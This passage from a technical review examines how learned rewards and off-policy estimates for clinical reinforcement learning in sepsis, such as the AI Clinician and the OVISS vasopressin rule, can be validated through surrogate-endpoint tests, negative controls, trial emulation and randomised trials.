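How much of an estimated benefit could reach patients also depends on how doctors react, because off-policy evaluation assumes that they always follow the policy. Suppose a policy would save four patients in a hundred if always followed, all through decisions where it disagrees with the doctor. If doctors accept a random half of those recommendations, and each matters equally, the policy saves two. If they accept only the ones that make little difference, it saves almost nobody.

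Researchers have also checked the AI Clinician's safety without putting patients at risk. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and then assessed the system against them. In Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the system ran in "shadow mode", so the doctors on duty did not see its advice. Off-duty intensive-care doctors reviewed batches of patient data instead.

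Imperial College London planned *AI Clinician XP2* as the next step. The study would run the system live at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, to test feasibility before a large randomised trial of patient outcomes. It may never have started. Imperial last updated the registry entry in February 2023, the planned completion date passed that June, and the registry now lists the status as "unknown". The search in December 2026 found no published results from the shadow-mode study or the bedside one.

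### Trials of fluids and early vasopressors

Randomised trials of the same drugs offer an indirect check on the AI Clinician. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* notes that the AI Clinician's policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor on average than clinicians gave. Several trials have since tested changes in that direction as fixed strategies.

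Two large trials of restricting fluids, CLASSIC in intensive care and CLOVERS in patients recently arrived at hospital, found no reduction in deaths. *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026) summarizes the earlier evidence from emergency departments and intensive care similarly, but adds that the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an important benefit or harm.

The ARISE FLUIDS trial tested a combination closer to the AI Clinician's average advice. It enrolled emergency patients with septic shock who had already received one to two litres of fluid, according to Critical Care Reviews' *ARISE FLUIDS*. Doctors either limited further fluid and started vasopressors early, or gave more fluid and started vasopressors later. St Emlyn's' *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* reports that 1,000 patients took part and received their assigned strategy for six to 24 hours. The main outcome was days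 alive and out of hospital by day 90. Clinicians writing on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal about what appears to be this trial describe nearly identical outcomes in the two groups, with no difference in deaths at 90 days.

Offline estimates of the benefit of sepsis policies vary greatly. The AI Clinician's estimated return, taken literally, implies that mortality would fall from about 17% to 2% or less, while Raghu and colleagues estimated a fall of 2.7 percentage points. A trial of 1,000 patients would very likely detect a 15-point fall but could easily miss one of 2.7 points. If 20% of patients died in each group of 500, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about five points either way.

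### What a null result leaves possible

A policy that chooses between two strategies for each patient could reduce deaths even if a trial finds no difference between using one strategy for everyone and using the other. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient. With less fluid, 10% of the first kind and 30% of the second die, and with more fluid the rates are reversed. A trial would find that 20% of patients die under either strategy, but a policy that could tell the two kinds apart and give each the better strategy would reduce that to 10%.

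The same reasoning limits how large the gain can be. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which less fluid lowers a patient's risk of death compared with more fluid, which is negative if less fluid is worse. If the average of $\delta$ is zero, a policy that always picks the better strategy improves on either fixed strategy by

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\delta,0)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|\delta|$$

To save 15 patients in every 100, the choice of strategy would have to change patients' risk of death by an average of 30 percentage points, in one direction or the other. If 17% of patients die under each strategy, switching to the other strategy would have to prevent about seven in eight of those deaths. It would also have to be possible to tell from the recorded variables which strategy each patient needed. That is very hard to believe for fluids in sepsis. A gain of 2.7 points is much more plausible because it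 requires an average effect of only 5.4 points.

The limit applies only to choosing between those two strategies. The AI Clinician can choose from 25 doses and change its recommendation every four hours, so it has more room to improve on a fixed strategy. But it has to improve on doctors who already adjust doses to the patient, and they may already achieve some of the available benefit. *ARISE FLUIDS* also changed treatment for a day at most, in emergency departments, while the AI Clinician learned from longer stretches of intensive care. The trials are therefore strong evidence against the largest claims but provide little evidence about the modest ones.

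### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock first with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and may add another, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to learn a rule for when to add vasopressin. The rule makes one decision an hour for up to 120 hours. The reward function combines death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

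The researchers then applied the rule to 10,217 patients in three other databases, covering 227 US hospitals. It would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, compared with the 31% who received it from their doctors, and would have started it when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. The rule's estimated return, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (interval 15 to 52). The odds of death were lower when an hour's treatment matched the rule (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

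This external validation on records, which most studies in this field lack, shows that the rule's apparent advantage extends beyond five California hospitals. But no doctor treated a patient by the rule. If doctors everywhere tend to hold vasopressin back until a patient is deteriorating, the same confounding will appear in every database. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) reports that patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels died more often, and attributes this to how ill they were, not to the exact timing.

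The published counts also suggest poor overlap between the rule and doctors' decisions. Of the patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin, 2,362 received it, but only 338 of them started it in the recommended hour. If these counts all describe the external patients, another 509 neither received vasopressin nor would have under the rule, so treatment matched the rule throughout for about 850 patients, or 8%. If the rule is deterministic, the importance-sampling estimate depends only on those patients.

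Kalimouttou and colleagues tested for hidden confounding in several ways, and the results are not very reassuring. The E-value was only 1.46, so fairly weak hidden confounding could explain the whole association, and confounding of about 1.27 on the same scale would make it statistically insignificant. The database lacked the source of the infection and when doctors controlled it, either of which might confound the association that strongly. Another check used an outcome that the rule shouldn't affect, whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour. The rule passed, but severe illness raises the risk of death in odd and even hours alike, so this check could hardly have detected confounding by severity.

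The association also depended on analytic choices. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11).

Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their rule with three simple ones, each associated with worse survival than the clinicians' decisions. Two of these start vasopressin late, either at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 µg/kg/min or after at least twelve hours of shock, and the third starts it only when lactate is above 4 mmol/L. The comparison didn't include the obvious alternative of starting early in nearly everyone. If that worked just as well, hospitals could have the benefit without the algorithm. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care specialist, told CHEST Physician that OVISS doesn't show reinforcement learning to be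 better than clinicians at these decisions.

### What the vasopressin trials found

Doctors had tested vasopressin in randomised trials long before OVISS. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* summarises the two best known. VASST compared norepinephrine alone with norepinephrine plus vasopressin in 778 patients, and VANISH compared the two drugs as initial treatment. In both, vasopressin reduced the need for norepinephrine but did not reduce deaths overall.

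That pattern matters for OVISS because its reward gives credit for a lower norepinephrine dose. The reward also depends on changes in blood pressure. *Adjunctive terlipressin versus placebo in the treatment of refractory septic shock* (Xiang and Pan, 2025) describes a trial in which terlipressin, a drug similar to vasopressin, maintained blood pressure better than placebo but did not improve survival. A policy could therefore earn a higher return by giving more vasopressin even if no more patients survived. OVISS does report a gain on the mortality part of the reward alone, but that estimate comes from the same reweighted patients.

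Timing is the best argument for expecting OVISS to do better than the trials. In VASST, vasopressin seemed to benefit patients on lower doses of norepinephrine. Of those who received it, 26.5% died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those who received norepinephrine alone. This fits the OVISS rule, which starts vasopressin early. However, Kalimouttou and colleagues cite a p-value of 0.10 for the difference in effect between less and more severe shock, so that difference could easily be chance. VANISH also started vasopressin early. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, its patients were on a median norepinephrine dose of 0.16 µg/kg/min at the time, slightly below the 0.20 at which the OVISS rule would start vasopressin.

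*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading AI studies, calls the OVISS benefit larger than expected and urges caution. It cites a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04) with vasopressin-type drugs. About 41% of the external patients in OVISS died, so a risk ratio of 0.95 would mean about two fewer deaths per hundred patients. The OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 would mean about five fewer, if it measured the effect of the rule.

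Patient selection can't easily explain why OVISS estimates a larger benefit than the trials do, because its rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients. Suppose treating everyone would save two patients in a hundred, while treating only those selected by the rule would save five. Vasopressin would then have to cause three deaths among the 13 patients the rule leaves out, raising their risk of death by about 23 percentage points. At the favourable end of the trials' pooled interval, though, treating everyone would also save five in a hundred, and the two estimates would agree. The OVISS estimate therefore looks optimistic, though the trials don't rule it out.

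A more direct test of early vasopressin is under way. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, or VASSPR, describes 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that switch between a lower and a higher threshold for starting the drug, in an order set at random. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The thresholds lie on either side of the doses in OVISS:

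| Vasopressin strategy | Dose of other vasopressors at the start (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|
| VASSPR, lower threshold | 0.10 |
| VANISH, median | 0.16 |
| OVISS rule, median | 0.20 |
| Clinicians in OVISS, median | 0.37 |
| VASSPR, higher threshold | 0.40 |

BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of July 2026, but the December search found no results. If fewer patients die with the lower threshold, that will support the direction of OVISS's advice, but showing that the learned rule is better than a fixed threshold would take a trial that compares the two. The OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

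## What validation would justify relying on a learned reward?

A randomised trial of a learned policy can measure both the estimation gap and the proxy gap in real patients. It is the most expensive test, so it makes sense to run cheaper ones first and drop the rewards and policies that fail them.

| Test, in order | Gap it addresses | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reward with outcomes in new patients and past trials | Proxy gap | Treatments unlike those in the trials |
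| Check overlap, balance and negative controls | Estimation gap | Confounding the checks can't detect, and any fault in the reward |
| Reproduce a known trial result from the same records | Both | Accuracy for other treatments |
| Ask clinicians about treatments not given | Mainly the estimation gap | Mistakes that clinicians share |
| Run the policy silently beside usual care | Neither directly, but it finds practical failures | Whether patients would benefit |
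| Randomise patients or hospitals | Both | Other settings and later versions of the policy |

### Treatment effects on the reward and on outcomes

A learned reward should at least predict outcomes in patients and hospitals whose data were not used to fit it. CN-PR, the reward learned from discharge summaries, did so in Boston and Amsterdam. Passing this test shows that a reward can measure how ill patients are, but using it to choose treatments requires that whatever raises the reward also improves the outcome.

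Medical statisticians test this across randomised trials. In *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025) describe three levels of evidence for a surrogate endpoint. The lowest is biological plausibility, and the next is a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome among individual patients. The highest is a correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and treatment effects on the outcome. To measure it, as *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* explains, researchers plot one against the other, with each trial as a single point, and fit a line:

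$$\beta_i=a+b\,\alpha_i+e_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial $i$, $\beta_i$ is its effect on the outcome, and $e_i$ is the part of $\beta_i$ that the line doesn't explain. The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\beta$ that the line explains. Randomisation makes both effects causal, so the correlation can't come from sicker patients getting more treatment.

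One surrogate that passes this test is the three-year decline in glomerular filtration rate, which measures how fast the kidneys filter blood. In an analysis of 66 trials, treatment effects on this decline had a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.97 (interval 0.82 to 1.00) with effects on kidney failure and related outcomes. The intercept $a$ was close to zero, so treatments that left the decline unchanged made little difference to those outcomes.

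The SOFA score, which many sepsis rewards use, does much worse. *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials* (De Grooth, Geenen and colleagues, 2017) covers 87 intensive-care trials that reported both SOFA and deaths.

| SOFA measure | Trials | Share of effects on mortality explained |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 87 | 9% |
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 3% |
| Change from baseline | 25 | 32% |

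Treatment effects on the fixed-day score explained almost none of the effects on mortality, and the link was even weaker in the largest and best-conducted trials. Earlier studies had found that the score predicted death reasonably well in individual patients. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the patient who died had the higher score 73% to 85% of the time.

This matters for how a reward uses SOFA. If each step's reward is the fall in the score, the undiscounted total is the change from baseline, the better of the two measures. A reward for a low score at every step, like *MedGym*'s, is closer to the fixed-day version. De Grooth and colleagues conclude that change from baseline reliably reflects effects on mortality, which seems too strong because an $R^2$ of 32% leaves most of the variation in those effects unexplained. It is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.57,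 and Germany's health technology agency counts 0.85 as high, although *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* points out that this cut-off is arbitrary. The percentages are also rough, because half the trials had 64 patients or fewer.

Researchers could test a learned reward in the same way if they had patient-level data from enough trials. They would add up each patient's reward, find the difference between the two arms of each trial, and plot it against the difference in deaths. They would have to leave out any final reward for survival, because it would automatically correlate with deaths. The data should include trials in which an obvious measure misled doctors, such as the trials of 546C88 and tight glucose control. CN-PR, *medR* and Lim and Lee's heparin reward have been checked against patient records, but their developers reported no test of this kind.

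The fitted line also helps determine the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a significant effect on the outcome. Suppose a two-point increase in return is associated with one fewer death per hundred patients, and predictions for a new trial are uncertain by three deaths per hundred either way. A policy would then have to raise the return by more than six points before anyone could confidently predict fewer deaths.

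Passing the test for one kind of treatment doesn't validate a reward for another. Taylor and colleagues note that LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular deaths with statins but appears less predictive with fibrates, another class of lipid-lowering drug. A learned policy may also combine treatments in ways no trial has tested.

### Checks on the estimate

To test the estimated return, researchers should fix the reward, its weights, the time step and the estimator before they see any results. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* tried 14 rewards. If 14 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 51%. A standard correction for 14 comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0036. At that threshold, the study's gain of +0.0101 would be significant but its gain of +0.0069 would not.

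Next, researchers can check whether the data cover the policy. The usual rule of thumb is an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients. Lee and colleagues' diuretic policy met this threshold, but most sepsis policies fall far below it. A policy that fails could defer to clinicians wherever data are scarce. Researchers can also check covariate balance, meaning that reweighted treatment groups look alike. They should report more than one estimator, not counting the values a policy learned in training. In about 450 training runs on the stroke registry, those values were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE).

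A *negative control* is an outcome that the treatment can't affect but that shares the real outcome's other causes. The simplest kind is a measurement taken before treatment and left out of the patient's recorded state. In the earlier example, two treatments, A and B, have no effect, but doctors give A mostly to mildly ill patients. Half of all patients are severely ill, compared with 20% of those given A. If an analyst used severity on arrival as the outcome, "always A" would appear to cut the share of patients who arrived severely ill from 50% to 20%. Treatment can't change how ill patients were when they arrived, so the estimate must be confounded.

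A negative control is only useful if severity affects it strongly. In the OVISS study of vasopressin, the control was whether a patient died in an odd or an even hour, which has little to do with how ill the patient was. Even a good control can miss a hidden factor that affects survival but not the control. A reward that favoured death could also pass every check in this group, since none of them tests whether the reward is worth maximising.

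### Reproducing a known trial result

*Target trial emulation* means writing the protocol for a randomised trial that would answer the question, then following it as closely as existing records allow. The protocol specifies who is eligible, which treatment strategies to compare, when follow-up starts and which outcome to measure. Spear and colleagues found that none of the reinforcement learning studies they cited on sepsis or breathing tube removal had emulated a target trial.

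Writing the protocol helps prevent timing errors. Suppose 200 patients are in shock, and doctors plan to give half of them, chosen at random, a useless drug after four hours. Ten patients in each half die before then, and 20% of the rest die later. An analyst who groups patients by whether they received the drug will find 18 deaths among 90 treated patients, or 20%, and 38 among 110 untreated patients, or about 35%. The drug looks effective because patients had to survive four hours to receive it. An emulation avoids this error by starting follow-up at the same moment for everyone and counting the early deaths under both strategies, since those patients' care was consistent with both until they died.

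Emulating a trial whose result is already known tests the whole method. Tight glucose control is a good candidate because many hospitals adopted it during the years MIMIC-III covers. Researchers could estimate both mortality and the learned return under tight and conventional control, using the same patient states and estimator planned for the new policy. Tight control should show higher mortality, as it did in NICE-SUGAR, and a lower return. If the mortality result is wrong, the fault lies in the estimation. If it is right but tight control has the higher return, the fault is probably in the reward. Few other tests on hospital records can separate the two gaps.

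The test is not very precise. NICE-SUGAR found a difference of 2.6 percentage points with about 3,000 patients in each group. If the records provide an effective sample size of 400 for each strategy, the 95% interval will extend about six points either way, so the test would catch only large errors. The ARDS Network trial found a larger difference, 8.8 points, but few doctors now give the large breaths it found harmful, so recent records would include few patients treated that way. Ordinary hospital records contain no patients treated with the drug 546C88.

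Researchers should also choose the trials in advance, since someone who knows a trial's result can adjust the analysis until it matches. At least one trial should have found a real effect, because a method that pulls every estimate towards zero would reproduce the null results for fluids and vasopressin.

### Asking about treatments not given

Clinicians can supply some of what the records lack by judging what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. These judgements are called *counterfactual annotations*.

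Adding clinicians' judgements about untried treatments to the data as extra patients can give wrong estimates, even when every judgement is correct. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) illustrates this with two equally common kinds of patient. One kind always has a reward of 1 and the other always has 0, whatever the treatment, so every policy is worth 0.5. The records contain one patient of each kind. Suppose a clinician correctly judges that the first patient would also have scored 1 under the other treatment, and an analyst adds that judgement as a third patient. Two of the three patients now have a reward of 1, so the estimate for a new policy becomes 2/3 instead of 0.5.

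Tang and Wiens instead divide each patient's weight between the real outcome and the annotations. For a single decision with every alternative annotated and equal weights, a patient in state $s$ who received treatment $a$ contributes

$$\pi(a\mid s)\,r+\sum_{a'\neq a}\pi(a'\mid s)\,g^{a'}$$

where $r$ is the observed reward and $g^{a'}$ is the clinician's estimate for treatment $a'$. Suppose a patient went without a drug and died, and a clinician thinks the drug would have given a 60% chance of survival. A policy that gives the drug 80% of the time then gets 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, from this patient.

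Repeated decisions are harder to annotate because the clinician has to predict what would happen if the patient received a different dose now and the new policy made the choices from then on. Clinicians would find it easier to assume usual care afterwards. Tang and Wiens compared both assumptions in a sepsis simulator, using 1,000 simulated patients at a time.

| Method | Typical error | Rank correlation with true value | Effective sample size |
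|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, no annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 | 77 |
| Annotations added as new patients | 0.128 | 0.09 | 207 |
| Weight divided, new policy assumed afterwards | 0.013 | 0.995 | 994 |
| Weight divided, usual care assumed afterwards | 0.070 | 0.96 | 994 |
| The same, corrected with a model of the patients | 0.028 | 0.98 | 994 |

These results are impressive, but the annotations came from the simulator and covered every alternative at every step. Annotating the standard sepsis task that fully would take up to 7.4 million judgements. The effective sample sizes in the last column also need care, because they are 994 in all three bottom rows even though the error is five times as large in one as in another. The measure counts a clinician's opinion as if it were an outcome, so it would stay high even if every clinician were wrong.

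*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) seeks a method that tolerates mistakes in annotations. It starts from doubly robust estimation and uses annotations to fit the predictions, but corrects those predictions only with real outcomes. Suppose half of a group of similar patients receive a drug, 70% of those treated survive, and clinicians believe that 90% of the untreated would have survived with it. Averaging the two rates equally puts survival under "always treat" at 80%. *CANDOR*'s estimator also starts with a prediction of 80%, but survival among treated patients was ten points lower, so the correction brings the estimate down to 70%.

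This correction works only when some patients received the treatment and the analyst knows how likely each was to get it. If nobody received the drug, nothing can correct the 90%, and this is when annotations are needed most. Hidden confounding can also cause the correction to make an estimate worse. If doctors gave a helpful drug mainly to the sickest patients, an experienced clinician might judge its effect correctly, but the correction would pull the estimate back towards the misleading survival rates in the records.

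Even with a correction, bad annotations make an estimate noisier. In *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026) worked out when another annotation is worth adding. Suppose doctors choose a treatment 10% of the time, and it has ten recorded patients, of whom about half survive. If annotators are as variable as real outcomes but 20 points too optimistic on average, four annotations are optimal under the formula for one treatment considered alone. With 13 or more, the estimate is worse than with none. If the annotators' bias is below about 10 points, every extra annotation helps. Choosing annotations by this method reduced the mean squared error by 21% in a synthetic clinical problem, compared with using none. Like *CANDOR*, the method covers only single decisions.

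Language models could supply annotations cheaply. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) had five models predict patients' potassium or sodium levels after different doses, then converted the predictions into rewards. The annotations helped most when the policy's doses differed greatly from those in the records, and the benefit levelled off as more annotations were added. But the reward depends on a single laboratory value, and the formula as printed penalizes dangerous levels only lightly. If the upper limit of normal for potassium is 5, a level of 7.5, which can stop the heart, still scores 0.61 out of 1. Better annotations would make estimates of this reward more accurate without making the reward a better guide to patient benefit.

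Annotation also works better for some rewards than others. A doctor can estimate a patient's chance of survival, but can hardly estimate the total reward a neural network would have assigned to the stay. For a learned reward, it might be more useful to ask clinicians to rank two treatments for the same patient and check whether the reward ranks them as they do.

### From silent running to a randomised trial

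A policy that passes these tests can run silently on live data, with its advice hidden from doctors, as the AI Clinician did. A laboratory result that appears at noon in a cleaned database may not reach the bedside system until two o'clock, a delay that only a live run would reveal. Researchers can also measure how often the policy disagrees with doctors and check whether the reward still predicts outcomes in new patients. They can't tell whether the advice would help, because every patient still receives usual care.

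That takes randomisation, and the simplest design assigns each patient to the policy or to usual care. One difficulty is that doctors who see the policy's advice for one patient may start treating their other patients the same way, which shrinks the measured difference. A *cluster-randomised trial* avoids this by assigning whole wards or hospitals. It needs more patients, since those in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The sample size must grow by a factor of

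$$1+(m-1)c$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per hospital and $c$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same hospital. With 100 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.01, the trial has to be twice as large. Hospitals that switch between strategies, as in the VASSPR trial of vasopressin, recover some of that loss because each can be compared with itself.

A *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial*, or SMART, randomises the same patients more than once. Doctors might assign patients in septic shock to less or more fluid, then assign those whose blood pressure is still low after six hours to vasopressin or extra norepinephrine. This tests four simple policies at once, including "less fluid, then vasopressin if pressure stays low." If half of 1,000 patients still have low pressure at six hours, about 375 will have been treated according to that policy, with an effective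 sample size of 333. The treatment probabilities are known exactly, so hidden reasons for treatment can't distort the weights. But a SMART can handle only a few decisions, so a policy with 25 possible doses and 18 steps has to be compared as a whole with usual care.

Before the trial starts, researchers should publish the return and death rate they expect under the policy. Afterwards, they could measure the estimation gap by comparing predicted with actual return, and check whether the reward tracked benefit by comparing the difference in return between the two arms with the difference in deaths. The trial would also add a point to the trial-level plot for that reward.

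### How large the trial must be

For two equal groups with death rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of patients needed in each is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Raghu and colleagues' abstract reported a reduction of up to 3.6 points in a group where 13.7% died. Detecting 13.7% against 10.1% takes about 1,265 patients per arm. The same formula can be applied to other estimates:

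| Estimate | Death rates | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician's return, taken literally | 17% and 2% | 56 |
| Raghu and colleagues, largest reduction | 13.7% and 10.1% | 1,265 |
| Raghu and colleagues, central estimate | 13.7% and 11.0% | 2,320 |
| Largest reduction, halved because doctors reject some advice | 13.7% and 11.9% | 5,400 |
| Diuretic policy | 6.2% and 5.7% | 35,100 |

Researchers often object that trials like these are too slow and costly, especially when a policy may be out of date before the results arrive. This objection has some merit for the diuretic policy, but much less for the most dramatic estimates, because detecting a large benefit takes few patients. If the AI Clinician really cut mortality from 17% to 2%, a trial of little more than a hundred patients would probably show it.

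Delaying adoption to run a trial can also lead to deaths, though fewer than it may seem. If a policy prevents 3.6 deaths per hundred patients, about 46 people in a control group of 1,265 would die who might have lived under the policy. If hospitals adopt a policy without a trial and it raises mortality by 2.6 points, as tight glucose control did in NICE-SUGAR, it would cause 2,600 additional deaths among the first 100,000 patients. Investigators can stop a trial early if interim analyses show benefit or harm.

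A trial could be smaller if its main outcome were the learned reward, since a continuous score usually needs fewer patients than a count of deaths. De Grooth and colleagues add that organ failure matters to patients in itself and that many causes of death in intensive care cannot be treated. Those are good reasons to measure organ failure, but a short trial with a surrogate outcome can miss harms. Such a trial would support a claim about survival only if the reward had already passed the trial-level test.

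### What checklists and regulators ask about the reward

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking whether the algorithm had all the information that doctors used, how much of the data applies to the new policy, and whether the policy will behave as intended in practice. On the last point, they warn that rewarding only blood pressure could lead to harmful doses of vasopressors. They don't propose a test that a reward has to pass.

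*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* turns such advice into six steps:

1. Report FQE, and don't interpret the values from training alone if they are at least twice as large.
2. Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate an E-value for hidden confounding.
4. Subtract patients' predicted prognosis from the reward and see whether the gain survives.
5. Compare the result with causal methods that don't use reinforcement learning.
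6. Check whether results are stable across subgroups.

When the checklist was applied to three well-known clinical studies, including the AI Clinician, none had used FQE or reported anything for the last three steps. Its concrete thresholds are useful, but the checklist comes from one registry and nobody has validated it elsewhere. Only step 4 concerns the reward, and it mostly tests the estimate, because subtracting prognosis shouldn't change an exact comparison of two policies. A reward for tight glucose control could therefore pass all six steps even if tight control didn't benefit patients.

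The trial reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* asks researchers to justify a surrogate with evidence that it has been validated for the treatment, disease and population in question, or to state that no such evidence exists. It also asks them to report whether participants knew that the trial would measure a surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) provides a matching checklist for trial protocols. Of 109 trials from 2005 and 2006 with a surrogate as the main outcome, only 37 discussed whether it was valid. CONSORT-Surrogate is meant for randomised trials but could also be used for observational studies, and offline reinforcement learning would be a good place to start.

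DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting small, early studies of AI advice in live care, concentrates on safety, errors and how clinicians use the system, and has no item about reward functions. Since 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published a table of more than 100 surrogate endpoints that it may accept when approving drugs. A reward that researchers fitted for a single study would not be among them. In January 2025, the FDA also issued draft guidance on AI models used to support decisions about drugs. The evidence required depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a mistake would be, but the guidance sets no specific test for rewards.

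| Text | Written for | What it asks about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues, 2019 | Reinforcement learning studies | Warns against simplistic rewards |
| *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* | Offline clinical studies | Whether gains survive subtracting prognosis |
| DECIDE-AI | Early live studies of AI advice | Nothing specific |
| CONSORT-Surrogate | Trials with a surrogate as main outcome | Evidence of validation in the same setting |
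| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | AI used in decisions about drugs | Nothing specific |

Basu and colleagues argue that reward design should be benchmarked and published as a research contribution in its own right. That would at least give researchers a reason to run trial-level tests, which take a lot of work and produce no new policy.

### How much evidence each use needs

Someone ranking candidate policies for further study can accept a fair amount of error, because a mistake wastes only research time. The reward should still predict outcomes in new patients, the data should cover the actions the policies would take, and the ranking should stay much the same under different estimators. The ranking should also place random dosing below ordinary care.

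A proposal for a trial needs more validation, since patients will receive the treatment. It would be reasonable to require reproduction of a known trial result, a passed negative control, clinician review and a silent run. If the trial will count deaths, the reward doesn't need trial-level validation at this stage, because a bad reward would waste the trial but would not distort its result.

Before a policy guides care, it should pass a randomised trial that measures outcomes patients care about. A validated reward could then help developers assess updates to the policy when they can't repeat the trial for every new version. They could rely on the reward if treatments' effects on it had closely tracked their effects on survival across many trials of similar treatments, and if the update's estimated gain exceeded the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain in reward that predicts a survival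 benefit. Kidney researchers needed 66 trials to establish this kind of relationship for one measurement. Even then, the evidence would cover only updates that adjust familiar treatments, such as the timing of vasopressin, and not a switch to a new class of drug.
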